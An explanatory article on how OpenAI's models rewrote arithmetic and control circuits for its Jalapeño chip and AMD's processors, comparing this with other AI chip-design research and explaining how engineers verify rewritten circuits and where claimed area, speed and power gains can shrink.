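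OpenAI's most detailed results come from Jalapeño. According to 雷峰网, the models worked on the vector unit's floating-point addition and multiplication, conversion between number formats, special functions, and reductions, which combine a list of numbers into one, such as their sum. They also redesigned floating-point circuits in the matrix unit, including those for low-precision dot products, the same kind of calculation as in the example above.

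OpenAI described two individual circuits, both about 15% smaller after the rewrite. One of them, a multiplier, also had its latency, the time from input to result, cut from two clock cycles to one. Reducing latency usually requires more area. The models may have merged two pipeline stages, which would remove the registers between them. If those registers took up 15% of the old multiplier, removing them would account for the whole saving. But the multiplication would then have to finish within one clock cycle, so either the old design left a lot of time unused or the models also found faster logic. Outsiders can't tell which without the netlists.

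Going from two cycles to one delivers each result one cycle sooner, which helps when the next calculation depends on it. It doesn't necessarily double the number of multiplications per second, because a two-stage multiplier can usually take new inputs every cycle and so already produces one result per cycle once both stages are full. The surrounding control logic also has to read the result one cycle earlier.

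The adder kept its latency of two cycles, so the models must have saved area within the two stages, perhaps by using different logic or moving the registers to where they hold fewer bits. This improvement is less impressive than the multiplier's but probably easier to use, because the new adder can replace the old one without changes to the rest of the chip.

OpenAI estimates that the models saved about 13% of the standard-cell area in the whole vector unit and 10% in the whole matrix unit. Standard cells don't include the large memory arrays that hold an AI chip's data, so the chip as a whole shrank by a smaller percentage. Bring-up can show that the new circuits work at the intended speed, but it can't measure the area saved because OpenAI did not manufacture a second Jalapeño with the old circuits. The percentages therefore still depend on a comparison in software.

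Jalapeño's original design was probably easier to improve than AMD's. People had already optimized the components, but this was OpenAI's first chip, while AMD's engineers had revised the same blocks over several generations. A saving of 10% to 13% on Jalapeño is therefore only weak evidence that the models could do as well on AMD's GPU.

On the other hand, the models that worked on Jalapeño were much weaker than today's. OpenAI began using them on the design in early 2025, but reports of its post differ on which model it used. 凤凰网科技 names GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini, a small model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI may have used both, since both were available at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote only that "earlier generations" had helped to design the chip and bring it up, while its latest models were speeding up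 the work of optimizing and programming it. Either model would be near the bottom of any current ranking, but the one OpenAI used still found useful changes, which suggests that trying and testing many versions matters as much as the quality of each idea.

### How this compares with other research

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known earlier use of AI in chip design, changes a chip's layout but not its circuits. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) introduced the method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to place large components, such as memories, on the chip one at a time. The program is rewarded for layouts with short wires and little congestion. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs. VeoPlace, described in the Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can “See”*, also arranges components, but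 it uses a model that can interpret images as well as text. A better layout brings the same components closer together. A company could also rewrite the RTL, which can change how many multipliers and registers there are to place.

The dispute over AlphaChip also shows why the choice of baseline matters. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's method with older algorithms and a commercial tool, and found that these often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the comparison was unfair because the critics had not trained the program on other chips beforehand and had given it far less computing power. The argument went on for years, even though Google had published its method in *Nature* and released some of its code. Outsiders have much less information about AMD's circuits.

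Research on rewriting RTL with language models has grown quickly in 2026, and most of it uses the same basic loop. A model proposes new code, design software measures the resulting circuit, and the model tries again using the measurements. The instructions can be simple. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) gives the model a working circuit with its area, delay and power, and the product of the three, then asks for a correct circuit with a lower product. In later rounds, the model also receives an earlier attempt, its measurements, and how much it improved on the one before. The method also keeps training the model on its attempts while it works on the problem.

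A single score like this product can improve even when one of the measures in it gets worse. *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping a varied population of designs. It ranks a design lower if another is at least as good on power, area and delay and better on at least one of them. Among designs of equal rank, it prefers the one that draws the least power. The model then produces new versions of the selected designs. On a benchmark of 40 circuits, every final design was functionally correct, and POET achieved the best power on all 40. This is a strong result compared with other automatic methods, but a ranking doesn't show how much power the method saved, or whether an experienced engineer would have saved more.

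Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, observe that a poor synthesis algorithm can waste good RTL, and vice versa. They divide a circuit into regions and use a statistical model to predict whether each region would benefit more from new RTL or from changes to the synthesis algorithms. Language models then make the changes. On 16 designs, average power fell by 13.26% and area by 1.23%. The worst timing shortfall, which is how late the slowest signal arrives, improved by 103%. A 100% improvement would remove the shortfall entirely, so a typical circuit presumably went from missing its timing target to meeting it with a little time to spare.

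The power saving is close to OpenAI's 14%, but the researchers measured it against the benchmark's initial designs, which may have been much less well tuned than a block in AMD's flagship GPU. Part of the gain may also have come from the changes to the synthesis algorithms, while OpenAI attributes its results for AMD to rewriting the RTL.

*ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it measures its results against expert work. The circuit was a multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A language model wrote the first draft, and the system then improved it, varying how much the model reasoned at each step to save money. On average, the system closed 91% of the gap between the draft and a highly optimized design made by hand.

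Suppose the draft had an area of 200 and the expert design an area of 100. Closing 91% of the gap would reduce the area to 109. The researchers could accurately report a 45% reduction from the draft, although the circuit would still be 9% larger than the expert's.

Cuyckens and colleagues also tested whether organizing the model's lessons from earlier designs into a carefully built memory helps. They found no reliable gain over pasting the same notes together. This fits the impression from Jalapeño that the essentials are a capable model, accurate measurements and many attempts. Since every attempt costs money, they also reported the cost of the model's calls alongside the quality of the circuit, which OpenAI has not done for AMD.

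OpenAI's claim about AMD is more ambitious than the result in *ARES*, because its models are supposed to have improved on the expert designs they started from. According to 雷峰网, an unwritten rule of the industry is that gaining even 1% or 2% on such mature circuits is very expensive. Nvidia made a much larger gain on a familiar circuit, the adder, at least over what standard tools produce. But an adder has one simple job, while a GPU block may have to coordinate hundreds of operations, so AMD's result would be considerably harder to achieve.

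## How engineers, models and software tools split the work

OpenAI and AMD have published more about what the models changed than about who did which part of the job. 雷峰网 compared older design automation to a decorating crew that follows drawings, and wrote that OpenAI's models now held the role of "chief architect" (总架构师). But Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, says engineers still lead the work and make the final decisions. What little the companies have disclosed about AMD fits Ho's description better.

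### One change on its way into an AMD chip

Take the change from the dot-product example, which moves a row of registers two levels down a tree of adders so that they hold fewer bits. If a model had proposed this for one of AMD's blocks, the change would have passed through six steps:

| Step | Who does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the block and the goal | Probably AMD's engineers, with advice from OpenAI's | Inferred |
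| Proposing new RTL | OpenAI's models | Disclosed |
| Running Synopsys tools | OpenAI's models | Disclosed for the behaviour check and the PPA estimates |
| Judging the trade-offs | Perhaps models at first and engineers at the end | Unknown |
| Accepting the change | Probably AMD's engineers | Inferred |
| Merging it into the product | AMD | Disclosed, but without the procedure |

AMD almost certainly made the final decision on which blocks to include, since it owns the code and knows what limits the chip. If a multiplier array of 10,000 gates appears 256 times on a GPU, shrinking it by 5% saves 128,000 gates, while halving a 100,000-gate controller that appears only once saves 50,000. An engineer who works on the whole chip would know that the array offers the larger saving, but a model given only the controller's code would lack the information to work that out. OpenAI's engineers may have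 advised on which blocks suited their models. In July AMD described the partnership as "full-stack co-design", which is consistent with a joint choice.

The goal needs as much thought as the block. Moving the registers works at 1.6 GHz but not at 2.5 GHz, so someone has to give the model the target clock speed. They also have to tell it what it must not change, such as the number of cycles before a result appears. Otherwise it could spend days improving a circuit that AMD can't use.

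Writing the new RTL is the step that has clearly moved from engineers to models. It is less clear who came up with the ideas. An engineer might ask a model to make a block smaller, or tell it that the registers after the multipliers look wasteful. In the second case, the engineer had the idea and the model wrote the code. OpenAI's account of the AMD work doesn't distinguish between the two, though Greg Brockman's remarks about Jalapeño suggest that the models often worked without such hints.

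Before a model can try anything, people also have to connect it to the customer's code, cell library and design software, and make sure that the measurements it gets back are reliable. OpenAI has advertised for a software engineer to build "research infrastructure and tooling that help OpenAI models design silicon". Much of the setup only has to be done once. Setup may take weeks for the first block but an afternoon for the tenth, so if a five-month project included it, the next one could go faster.

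The models then run Synopsys's tools on their own proposals. A model can be wrong about its own circuit and still be useful, as long as the tools catch the mistake. The companies have not said whether the models also ran physical design, or whether AMD's engineers took over once a proposal looked good after synthesis.

Most proposals presumably fail, and sorting them can take more work than producing them. 雷峰网 argues that the method will be sustainable only if models learn from the tools' reports which directions are hopeless, and so avoid expensive checking and layout runs on them. If a model made 200 proposals for a block and a full run through synthesis and physical design took four hours, running them all would take 800 hours. If a ten-minute synthesis run on each proposal first eliminated nine out of ten, the total would fall to about 113 hours, and a company that can do 20 runs at once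 would finish in about six hours.

That still leaves 20 proposals. If an engineer needs a day to study each one, reviewing them takes four working weeks, far longer than the computing. A faster model would save this team little time, but one that gave the team five good proposals instead of 20 of mixed quality would save three weeks.

Reviewers also have to consider factors missing from a PPA score. Moving the registers in the dot-product circuit saves area, but leaves almost no time to spare at 1.6 GHz. An engineer who knows that the next version of the chip will run at 1.8 GHz should reject the change, because the next version would have to undo it. If the clock speed is staying the same, the engineer may accept it. A model could also make this judgement if someone gave it the plans for the next version.

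AMD's part is clearest at the end of the process, when it verified the gains on the CPU blocks. 雷峰网 concludes that some of the GPU changes had also entered AMD's established verification process, because AMD decided to manufacture them. That is a safe inference, since a chip company would not skip its normal checks for outside code. AMD's engineers would also have to answer for the block if it failed, which is a good reason for them to make the final decision.

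The companies have not explained why AMD put some of the changes into its recent tape-out and kept others for later versions, but timing may be the reason. Chip teams stop accepting most RTL changes some time before tape-out because every late change means repeating layout and checks. A good proposal that arrives after the cutoff has to wait for the next version. Other delayed changes may have needed matching changes in neighbouring blocks.

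OpenAI and AMD have not published how many engineers worked on the project, how much computing it used, or what share of the proposals AMD accepted. That share would be particularly useful for judging how the work was split. AMD's engineers were mostly approving the models' work if the company accepted one proposal in three, but if it accepted one in a thousand, sorting the proposals was a large part of the achievement, and it would matter a great deal whether people or software did it.

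### Who did what on Jalapeño

OpenAI says it applied "the same approach" to AMD's hardware as to its own chip, Jalapeño, so Jalapeño is the best guide to the undocumented steps. Three companies worked on that chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom brought specific knowledge. Broadcom, a large American company that sells networking chips and helps other companies turn their designs into chips, did the physical design and supplied the networking technology. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards, racks and system integration.

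OpenAI's own team averaged under 100 people. Over the roughly 16 months from the start of design to tape-out, they put in at most 1,600 engineer-months, or about 133 years of work for one engineer. The whole chip took more work, because this figure leaves out everyone at Broadcom. OpenAI's count also leaves out physical design, so it is comparable only to counts for other chips that do the same.

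According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team explore different implementations and complete each round of design, measurement and verification faster. It also helped optimize the arithmetic circuits, the source of the 10% to 13% savings in cell area. These descriptions are consistent with Ho's account that the models speed up work directed by a team of engineers, but they are too general to show how often an engineer overruled a model.

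The models took on more work once the chip existed and needed software. OpenAI's engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to get three AI models that were not in the original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one of them, GPT-OSS, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts, though the model as a whole gained less. Software is easier to hand over to AI than circuit design. An engineer can run a new program on the chip within minutes and discard it if it fails, whereas a faulty circuit may not be found until the chips return from the factory.

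OpenAI designed Jalapeño with this in mind. The programmer specifies where data sits on the chip and when one part sends it to another, and the timing is predictable. Many processors instead have caches, which automatically keep some data close by. Caches make programming easier, but they take up area and can make a program's speed hard to predict. A team that expects models to do much of the programming can leave more of these decisions to software. This may be a more important effect of AI on chip design than improving a multiplier by a few percent, because it changes what kind of chip is worth building.

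### Nine months, or sixteen, or thirty

Several figures for Jalapeño's development time are in circulation, and they are compatible once each has its start and end. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the start of design work in the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team. The hardware analyst Jon Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates tape-out to November 2025, roughly 16 months later. The well-known figure of nine months runs from the first RTL to tape-out, and the project took under 20 months from concept to first chip. Together these give the following calendar:

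| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Design work begins | Mid-2024 |
| First RTL | About February 2025 (nine months before tape-out) |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First chips | By about early 2026 (under 20 months from the start) |
| Public unveiling | June 2026 |
| First planned use in data centres | End of 2026 |

The project runs about 30 months from the first design work to the first planned use, so the nine months cover less than a third of it. OpenAI made this less clear in June by using the phrase "design to production", although in the same announcement it counted the nine months only up to tape-out, before any chips had been made.

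By this calendar, the first RTL dates from about the time OpenAI began using its models on the design, in early 2025. People had presumably settled much of the architecture before then. In the AMD project, the models were also given blocks whose purpose and place on the chip AMD had decided long before.

The timing also helps explain Brockman's remark that engineers would have needed another month to reach some of the models' ideas. He said this on a podcast in October 2025, as Briefly reported, only weeks before tape-out. When a design is about to go to the factory, an improvement that takes another month won't be in the chip, even though a month is a small saving in a 30-month project. OpenAI similarly says the models' work on arithmetic circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip "on schedule". The models may have helped more by getting extra improvements in before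 the deadline than by making the deadline earlier.

OpenAI believes that nine months is the fastest development cycle yet for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that OpenAI had halved typical development timelines and that other companies had already asked how it did so. If the halving refers to the period from RTL to tape-out, the typical project takes 18 months. OpenAI attributes its speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of its models in "parts of" the process.

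If the three causes contributed equally to a doubling of speed, each made the work about 1.26 times as fast (1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2), and the models alone would have cut 18 months to a little over 14. The equal split is arbitrary, but if Broadcom and the engineers contributed any of the speedup, the models' share is smaller than the headline figure. OpenAI also had the advantage of designing for a narrow purpose. Jalapeño only runs AI models that are already trained, and it doesn't have to keep older customers' software working.

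IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional association for electrical engineers, has published assessments of this work by people outside OpenAI, including the engineering professors Andrew Kahng, a critic of Google's AlphaChip, and Ankur Srivastava, and the founders of Verkor.io, a chip-design start-up. One view in its reporting is that Broadcom's help was essential. This is easy to believe, because a team can write excellent RTL and still fail to produce a working chip if signals don't get through the wiring on time or the design breaks the factory's rules. Companies learn much of how to avoid these problems from earlier chips.

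As Peddie notes, OpenAI had never designed a chip before Jalapeño, but Ho had worked on Google's TPUs, and Broadcom had taken many designs through manufacture. AMD has both kinds of experience in-house. People on both projects already knew how to get an advanced chip made, so neither project shows how far a team using models could get without such people.

### GPT-Synopsys

OpenAI and Synopsys want to sell a similar arrangement to other chip companies. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI published the AMD results, they announced GPT-Synopsys, a model they will train specifically to operate Synopsys's design tools. AMD's project was probably well under way by then, so most of it presumably relied on general-purpose models connected to the same kind of software.

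A general-purpose model can run a design tool if it has the manual and a way to issue commands, but it may use the tool like a beginner. For example, a timing report may list 3,000 signals that arrive late. A beginner might fix them one at a time, while an experienced engineer might notice that 2,900 of them pass through the same slow multiplier. Synopsys and OpenAI want the model to run the tools as an expert would, interpret the results, and improve the design over repeated runs.

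OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop GPT-Synopsys. The companies have not described the training method, but reinforcement learning would be a natural choice, since the tools can score every attempt automatically. A model could try thousands of ways of fixing late signals on practice circuits and learn which tend to work. *Alpha-RTL* already trains a model on its own attempts at one circuit at a time. GPT-Synopsys would presumably learn from many circuits in advance, so customers would not pay for its early mistakes.

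Engineers would give the model an objective, and AI agents would run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat until they had a verified version for an engineer to review. In the AMD project, the models already rewrote RTL and ran tools on the result. GPT-Synopsys would extend this to timing closure and verification closure, which take up much of the later part of a chip project. Timing closure means adjusting the design until every signal arrives on time under all the conditions the chip has to tolerate. Verification closure means working through a test plan until the tests have covered the intended behaviour and no serious failure is left.

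Much of timing closure happens during physical design, which Broadcom did for Jalapeño. If GPT-Synopsys works as its makers intend, models will take over some of the work for which OpenAI relied on Broadcom's experience. That would be a larger change than using models to rewrite arithmetic circuits. Timing closure is also harder, because fixing one late signal can push another cell out of place and make a different signal late.

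When a model rewrites an existing block, software can help with verification closure by comparing the new version with the old one. A new block has only a specification to check against, which people usually write in ordinary language. If the same model writes both the circuit and its tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both, and the faulty circuit will pass. Companies can reduce this risk by having an engineer write the most important tests, or at least check the model's interpretation before it starts.

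Customers would get the computing, the model and the tool licences in one package, running on OpenAI's servers. They could connect it to their own AI agents or use it through Synopsys's Autopilot platform. The package solves a problem with design-software licences, which commonly limit how many copies a customer can run at once. That limit suits engineers who start a few runs a day, but an agent could usefully start hundreds. But a single price makes it harder for a customer to tell whether it is paying mostly for the model or for the extra runs.

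Synopsys and OpenAI will share the revenue. They didn't announce a price or a launch date, but they said early work with leading semiconductor companies had begun.

To use the service, a chip company has to send its most valuable secrets to OpenAI's servers. The companies promise not to train the model on customers' data and to encrypt that data in storage and in transit. Customers can also set how long the service keeps their data, control who has access, and audit its use. These protections are sensible, but this encryption doesn't protect the code while the model is working on it, because the code ordinarily has to be readable then. During that time, the customer depends on access controls and on OpenAI keeping its promises.

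Companies that sell AI chips may be especially reluctant to upload an unreleased design to OpenAI, even under a good contract, because OpenAI designs chips too. By August it was well into developing the second generation of Jalapeño and had begun work on a third. AMD evidently accepted some arrangement of this kind, but most chip companies don't have OpenAI as a major customer or a warrant that ties OpenAI's interests to their share price, as AMD does.

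The promise not to train on customers' data also limits how quickly the model can improve. Companies such as AMD and Nvidia keep the best examples of circuit design in their private files, along with records of which proposals their engineers rejected and why. GPT-Synopsys will have to learn from other material, such as open-source circuits and designs that Synopsys or OpenAI owns. The announcement does not specify whether a log of the model's failed attempts to fix timing in a customer's circuit counts as the customer's data. Such a log would be excellent training material and might reveal little about the circuit.

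Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive of Synopsys, expects the partnership to help more companies develop advanced chips. The service could save a small team a lot of routine work with the tools. But under the plan an engineer still reviews the result, and a good review takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. A company like AMD has people who can look at a proposed multiplier and know what is likely to go wrong. A start-up that buys GPT-Synopsys because it can't hire such people would still need to find them, perhaps at a partner like Broadcom.

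## How a rewritten circuit is checked, and where gains can be lost

An experienced engineer can see that a rewritten multiplier is smaller, but can't tell by reading the RTL whether it gives the right answer for every input. Testing every input is usually impossible. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Engineers therefore rely on equivalence checking, which looks for a mathematical proof instead.

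### When the registers stay put

Suppose a block adds either B or C to A, depending on a control bit. The old version calculates both A + B and A + C and then picks one. The new version picks B or C first and then does a single addition, which saves an adder.

The checking software looks for any inputs that make the two versions produce different outputs. It analyzes the logic instead of trying every combination. If the control bit is 0, both versions calculate A + B, and if it is 1, both calculate A + C. For 64-bit numbers, those two cases cover all 2¹⁹³ combinations of inputs. If the rewrite had mixed up B and C, the software would return an example of inputs that give different results, and an engineer or a model could use it to find the mistake.

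Most blocks also contain registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones. If every register in the old version has a counterpart in the new one, the software can cut both circuits at the registers and compare the logic between them piece by piece. Engineers call this combinational equivalence checking. If both versions start with the same values after a reset and every piece of logic matches, their registers will still match after the first clock tick, and therefore after the second, and so on, so a proof about one clock cycle covers all later cycles.

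This method sometimes rejects a correct rewrite. A controller with three states might store them as 00, 01 and 10, and never reach 11. A rewrite can safely save a few gates by behaving differently at 11, but comparing the logic alone will show a difference. As 雷峰网 explains, someone first has to prove that the circuit can't reach that combination from reset. That is easy for a controller that cycles through three states. A block with 1,000 register bits has about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so no software can list them all.

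Some rewrites also rely on facts about other blocks, for example that two instructions never arrive together. Engineers can give the software such a fact as an assumption, but the proof then holds only if the assumption is true. So they have to check that the other block guarantees it, and check again if a later version of the chip changes that block.

### When the registers move

In the dot-product example, the old circuit stored sixteen products between its two stages, and the new one stores four sums. None of the new registers has a counterpart in the old circuit. The software needs a rule that connects their contents, which here is that each new register holds the sum of four old ones. It then has to prove that:

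- the rule holds after a reset, which it does if all the registers start at zero;
- if the rule holds at one tick, it also holds at the next, whatever inputs arrive;
- whenever the rule holds, both circuits give the same output.

Together, these cover every possible sequence of inputs from reset onwards. Engineers call this sequential equivalence checking. Finding the rule is usually the hard part. Software can simulate both circuits and look for values that always agree, but a rewrite that reorganizes a whole controller may have no simple rule.

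Without one, the software can still follow both circuits from reset and consider every sequence of inputs up to some length. If it finds no difference within 20 ticks, a fault that takes 21 ticks to appear may remain. The software may also run out of time or memory, which, as 雷峰网 notes, doesn't mean the circuit is wrong. Engineers can then divide the block into smaller parts and try again, or rely on simulation. But a cautious company may reject a change that nobody can prove correct, so some good improvements are probably lost here.

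A change in latency needs a different comparison. Jalapeño's multiplier now gives its result after one cycle instead of two, so it would fail a check that compared its output with the old circuit's at every cycle. Engineers have to set the software to compare each new output with the old circuit's output one cycle later. They also have to check the surrounding logic, because a block that still reads the multiplier at the old time may read the result of the next multiplication.

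### Losing data during a pause

Blocks that can pause are particularly easy to break. In a common arrangement, a block signals when it is ready for more data, and the block before it has to keep any data that the next one hasn't accepted. 雷峰网 points out that a register in the middle may be storing some of this data, so removing it can lose data even if the circuit's arithmetic is correct.

Imagine a block that passes each item of data on after one tick. When the next block pauses, the signal to stop reaches the previous block one tick late, so one more item arrives. The old version has a spare register for that item. The spare is empty whenever data flow smoothly, so it looks like a waste of area, and the new version leaves it out. This is what happens if the next block pauses at ticks 3 and 4:

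| Tick | Next block | New item arriving | Old version now holds | New version now holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready | A | A | A |
| 2 | Takes A | B | B | B |
| 3 | Paused | C | B and C | C |
| 4 | Paused | None | B and C | C |
| 5 | Takes the oldest item | None | C | Nothing |
| 6 | Takes the oldest item, if any | D | D | D |

At tick 3, the new version overwrites B with C. The next block receives A, B, C and D from the old version, but only A, C and D from the new one.

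The new version would pass a test with a million items and no pauses. A test with random pauses would expose this fault quickly, but in a real block an item may be lost only when several unusual events happen in the same cycle. If three independent events each happen once in 1,000 cycles, they coincide about once in a billion cycles. A simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second would take about 28 hours to reach one such cycle, while a finished chip running at 1 GHz would reach one every second. A sequential equivalence check treats the pause signal as another input that can change at any tick, so it could find the three-tick sequence that loses B without relying on chance.

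OpenAI has not said which of Synopsys's equivalence checks its models ran on AMD's blocks, or how they matched old registers with new ones. Synopsys (2026) lists some of the tools AMD used on its MI455X data-centre GPU, including VC Formal (which proves properties of a circuit), VCS (which simulates RTL) and VC LP (which checks power-saving features). The list is a supplier's publicity, and nothing ties it to OpenAI's changes, but AMD presumably puts its flagship GPU through similar checks.

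### From an estimate to a working chip

A rewrite can pass every equivalence check and still be no improvement. 雷峰网 gives the example of merging two groups of adders that are never in use at the same time. The synthesis report shows fewer cells, but in the layout some data must travel further to reach the shared adders. The longer wires and the selectors add delay, so the software may have to use larger, faster cells elsewhere to compensate.

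With invented but plausible numbers, a 14% saving in cell area could shrink like this:

| Stage | Old version | New version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| After synthesis | 10,000 | 8,600 | 14% |
| After physical design | 10,800 | 9,700 | 10% |
| After fixes for the final timing checks | 11,000 | 10,100 | 8% |

Both the original circuit and the rewritten one grow during physical design, because their wires need extra cells. Engineers therefore have to take both versions through that step to compare them fairly. The saving can increase as well as shrink during it, since a smaller circuit often has shorter wires.

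A block also takes up more silicon than its cells do, because the layout needs gaps for wires. If cells fill 80% of the old block, 10,000 units of cell area take up 12,500 units of silicon. If the new version has more wires crossing in the same place and cells can fill only 70% of it, its 8,600 units of cell area take up almost 12,300. The 14% saving in cell area then becomes a saving of less than 2% in silicon.

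A gain in speed can disappear when a different path becomes the slowest. Suppose a rewrite cuts a multiplier's delay from 600 to 500 picoseconds, which on its own would allow a 20% faster clock. If the rounding logic in the next stage takes 580 picoseconds, the clock can speed up by only about 3%. Engineers may still be able to use the other 80 picoseconds by replacing some of the multiplier's fast cells with smaller ones.

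Power is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate early. A circuit's switching power is roughly proportional to how often its signals change, the electrical load of its cells and wires, the clock frequency, and the square of the voltage. After synthesis, the software can only roughly estimate the load of the wires. It also needs a sample of the chip's workload, because a more efficient multiplier saves little power in a program that rarely multiplies.

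Removing registers saves the power needed to drive them, but may leave more logic between the remaining ones. Gates in a long stretch of logic can switch back and forth several times before they settle, and each change uses power. If the longer path forces AMD to raise the voltage by 5% to keep the same clock speed, switching power rises by about 10% in every block on that supply, which could easily cancel a saving in one block.

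The final timing checks repeat the calculation for different voltages, temperatures and manufacturing outcomes. Three possibilities for each would make 27 combinations, and the circuit has to work in all of them. Engineers can't test only the hottest case, because transistors at low voltage are sometimes slower when cold. The dot-product circuit has only 25 picoseconds to spare at 1.6 GHz, so it would fail if the silicon came out 5% slower than expected. Signals that arrive too soon can also cause errors by overwriting a value that the next register is still capturing. Engineers fix this by adding cells that only add delay, which uses up some of the area a shorter path saved.

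During bring-up, engineers can measure power and speed instead of predicting them, but mostly for the whole chip. Suppose a block uses 2% of a GPU's power and a rewrite makes it 14% more efficient. The GPU's power falls by about 0.3%, which is less than the normal difference between two chips of the same design. Even AMD might therefore struggle to confirm the gain by measurement unless it built both versions of the block side by side on a test chip.

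### The stage each result has reached

OpenAI's results are at quite different points on this path:

| Result | Furthest stage reported | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño multiplier and adder, each about 15% smaller | Bring-up | Cell area after synthesis |
| Jalapeño vector and matrix units, about 13% and 10% smaller | Bring-up | OpenAI's estimate of cell area |
| AMD flagship GPU, changes in the recent design | Tape-out | Part of the "up to 14%" result; stage of measurement not disclosed |
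| AMD flagship GPU, remaining changes | Production design files for later versions | Part of the same result |
| AMD's next flagship CPU, single-digit gains | Verified by AMD | Method not disclosed |

Jalapeño is the furthest along. In June, OpenAI reported that engineering samples were running in the lab at the frequency and power planned for production. By August, it had measured the chip's performance on three publicly available AI models. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, but its measured sustained power in those tests was no more than 550 watts. OpenAI was still testing whether the chip was reliable enough to deploy in large numbers, a process called production qualification.

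The successful bring-up that 凤凰网科技 reported is good evidence that the models' rewritten circuits work, and it rules out many faults that a software check can miss. The area savings are still estimates, though, and the whole-chip results don't show how much the rewrites contributed to speed or power.

The GPU changes in AMD's recent tape-out presumably passed the company's normal checks, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they included the block that gained 14%, which could be waiting for a later version. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the 14% was measured after synthesis or on a finished layout. A figure from a finished layout would be much more convincing because it would already include most of the losses described above.

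AMD's engineers confirmed the CPU gains, but their verification is harder to interpret. They may have repeated OpenAI's synthesis runs, or they may have taken the blocks through physical design and all the final timing checks. OpenAI has reported no tape-out for the CPU changes, so these may be further from production than the GPU changes.

### A processor that slowed down later

Some changes affect how many clock cycles a program needs without changing its results. Equivalence checks on the results can't catch a loss of speed, so engineers have to run programs and count the cycles. A change can look good or bad depending on how long the programs run.

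*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo project in which AI agents developed a small processor from a very simple starting design. People set the goals and approved the work, while the agents wrote the RTL and tested it. To run the processor without manufacturing it, the agents loaded it onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured.

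At one stage, the agents improved the processor's prediction of which instructions would come next, so that it could start on them early. They tested the change on CoreMark, a standard benchmark that repeats the same set of small tasks. The modified processor needed fewer cycles than the original in a test of 10 iterations, but 9.98% more in the full test of 8,000. The agent in charge of implementation rejected the change after two runs on the FPGA board. A full simulation confirmed the board's cycle count more than three hours later.

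Another agent then measured each iteration separately. From iteration 2 to 237, the modified processor used 2.62% fewer cycles than the original. It abruptly slowed down at iteration 238, and from 239 to 2,000 it used 10.29% more. At these rates, the slowdown would have cancelled the early savings by around iteration 300. A test of 250 iterations, 25 times as long as the agents' short test, would therefore still have made the modified processor look faster.

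The slowdown came from an older part of the design, a predictor that records which memory reads should wait. The processor can run instructions out of order, so it sometimes reads a memory location before an earlier instruction has written to it, and then has to repeat the read. After one such repeat, the predictor stored a setting that made the read wait until all earlier writes had finished. A read that waits this long never needs repeating, and the predictor updated its settings only after a repeat, so the slow setting stayed in place. The waiting read also occupied a place that other memory instructions could have used.

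The processor slowed abruptly but still gave the right answers. When the agents changed the predictor to clear its entry instead of storing the slow setting, the slowdown disappeared in a 400-iteration simulation. They also ran the new version's software on the original processor for 300 iterations and saw no slowdown, which ruled out the software as the cause.

Running the full benchmark on the final processor took 3.91 hours in simulation and 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to prepare the design for the board. Once the board's configuration existed, loading it and getting a result took about 27 seconds. Even so, in the records for three changes that the agents eventually adopted, they simulated 27 versions of the RTL but prepared only six for the FPGA and ran only two on the board.

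Timing threatened the gain from one of those changes, which let the processor more efficiently handle instructions that only copy a value between registers. After layout on the FPGA, a signal arrived 0.291 nanoseconds too late for the 130 MHz clock. To fix this by slowing the clock, the agents would have had to run it about 3.6% slower. They instead moved some of the data into a separate small memory, and the final processor met its timing target with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare.

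*From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) describes a similar disappointment with a different cause. AI agents repeatedly improved a processor that also runs instructions out of order. For one version, they designed a new branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go when it reaches a choice. A simplified software model, using a recording of a program's choices, projected fewer wrong guesses than before, but the actual circuit made more. Six versions later, the agents found that the predictor kept overwriting recent entries before they could prove useful.

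These projects used other circuits and procedures, so they didn't test OpenAI's claims, and a few failures can't establish how often such failures happen. Simple arithmetic circuits are less vulnerable. A multiplier's result depends only on its recent inputs, so it can't get stuck in a slow state after 237 iterations. The risk is greater in blocks that use stored information about past events to make decisions, such as predictors and cache controllers. OpenAI's models rewrote control and data-movement circuits for AMD as well as arithmetic ones, but OpenAI has not said whether any of those circuits work this way.

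AMD can look for such problems before tape-out with Synopsys's ZeBu emulators, special-purpose machines that run a chip's design far faster than ordinary simulation. It used them to test the MI455X with long and complex software. According to Synopsys, this exposed performance bottlenecks early enough for the design teams to work on them. If AMD ran the rewritten GPU blocks through similar tests, it had a good chance of catching a slowdown like the one in Tokyo.

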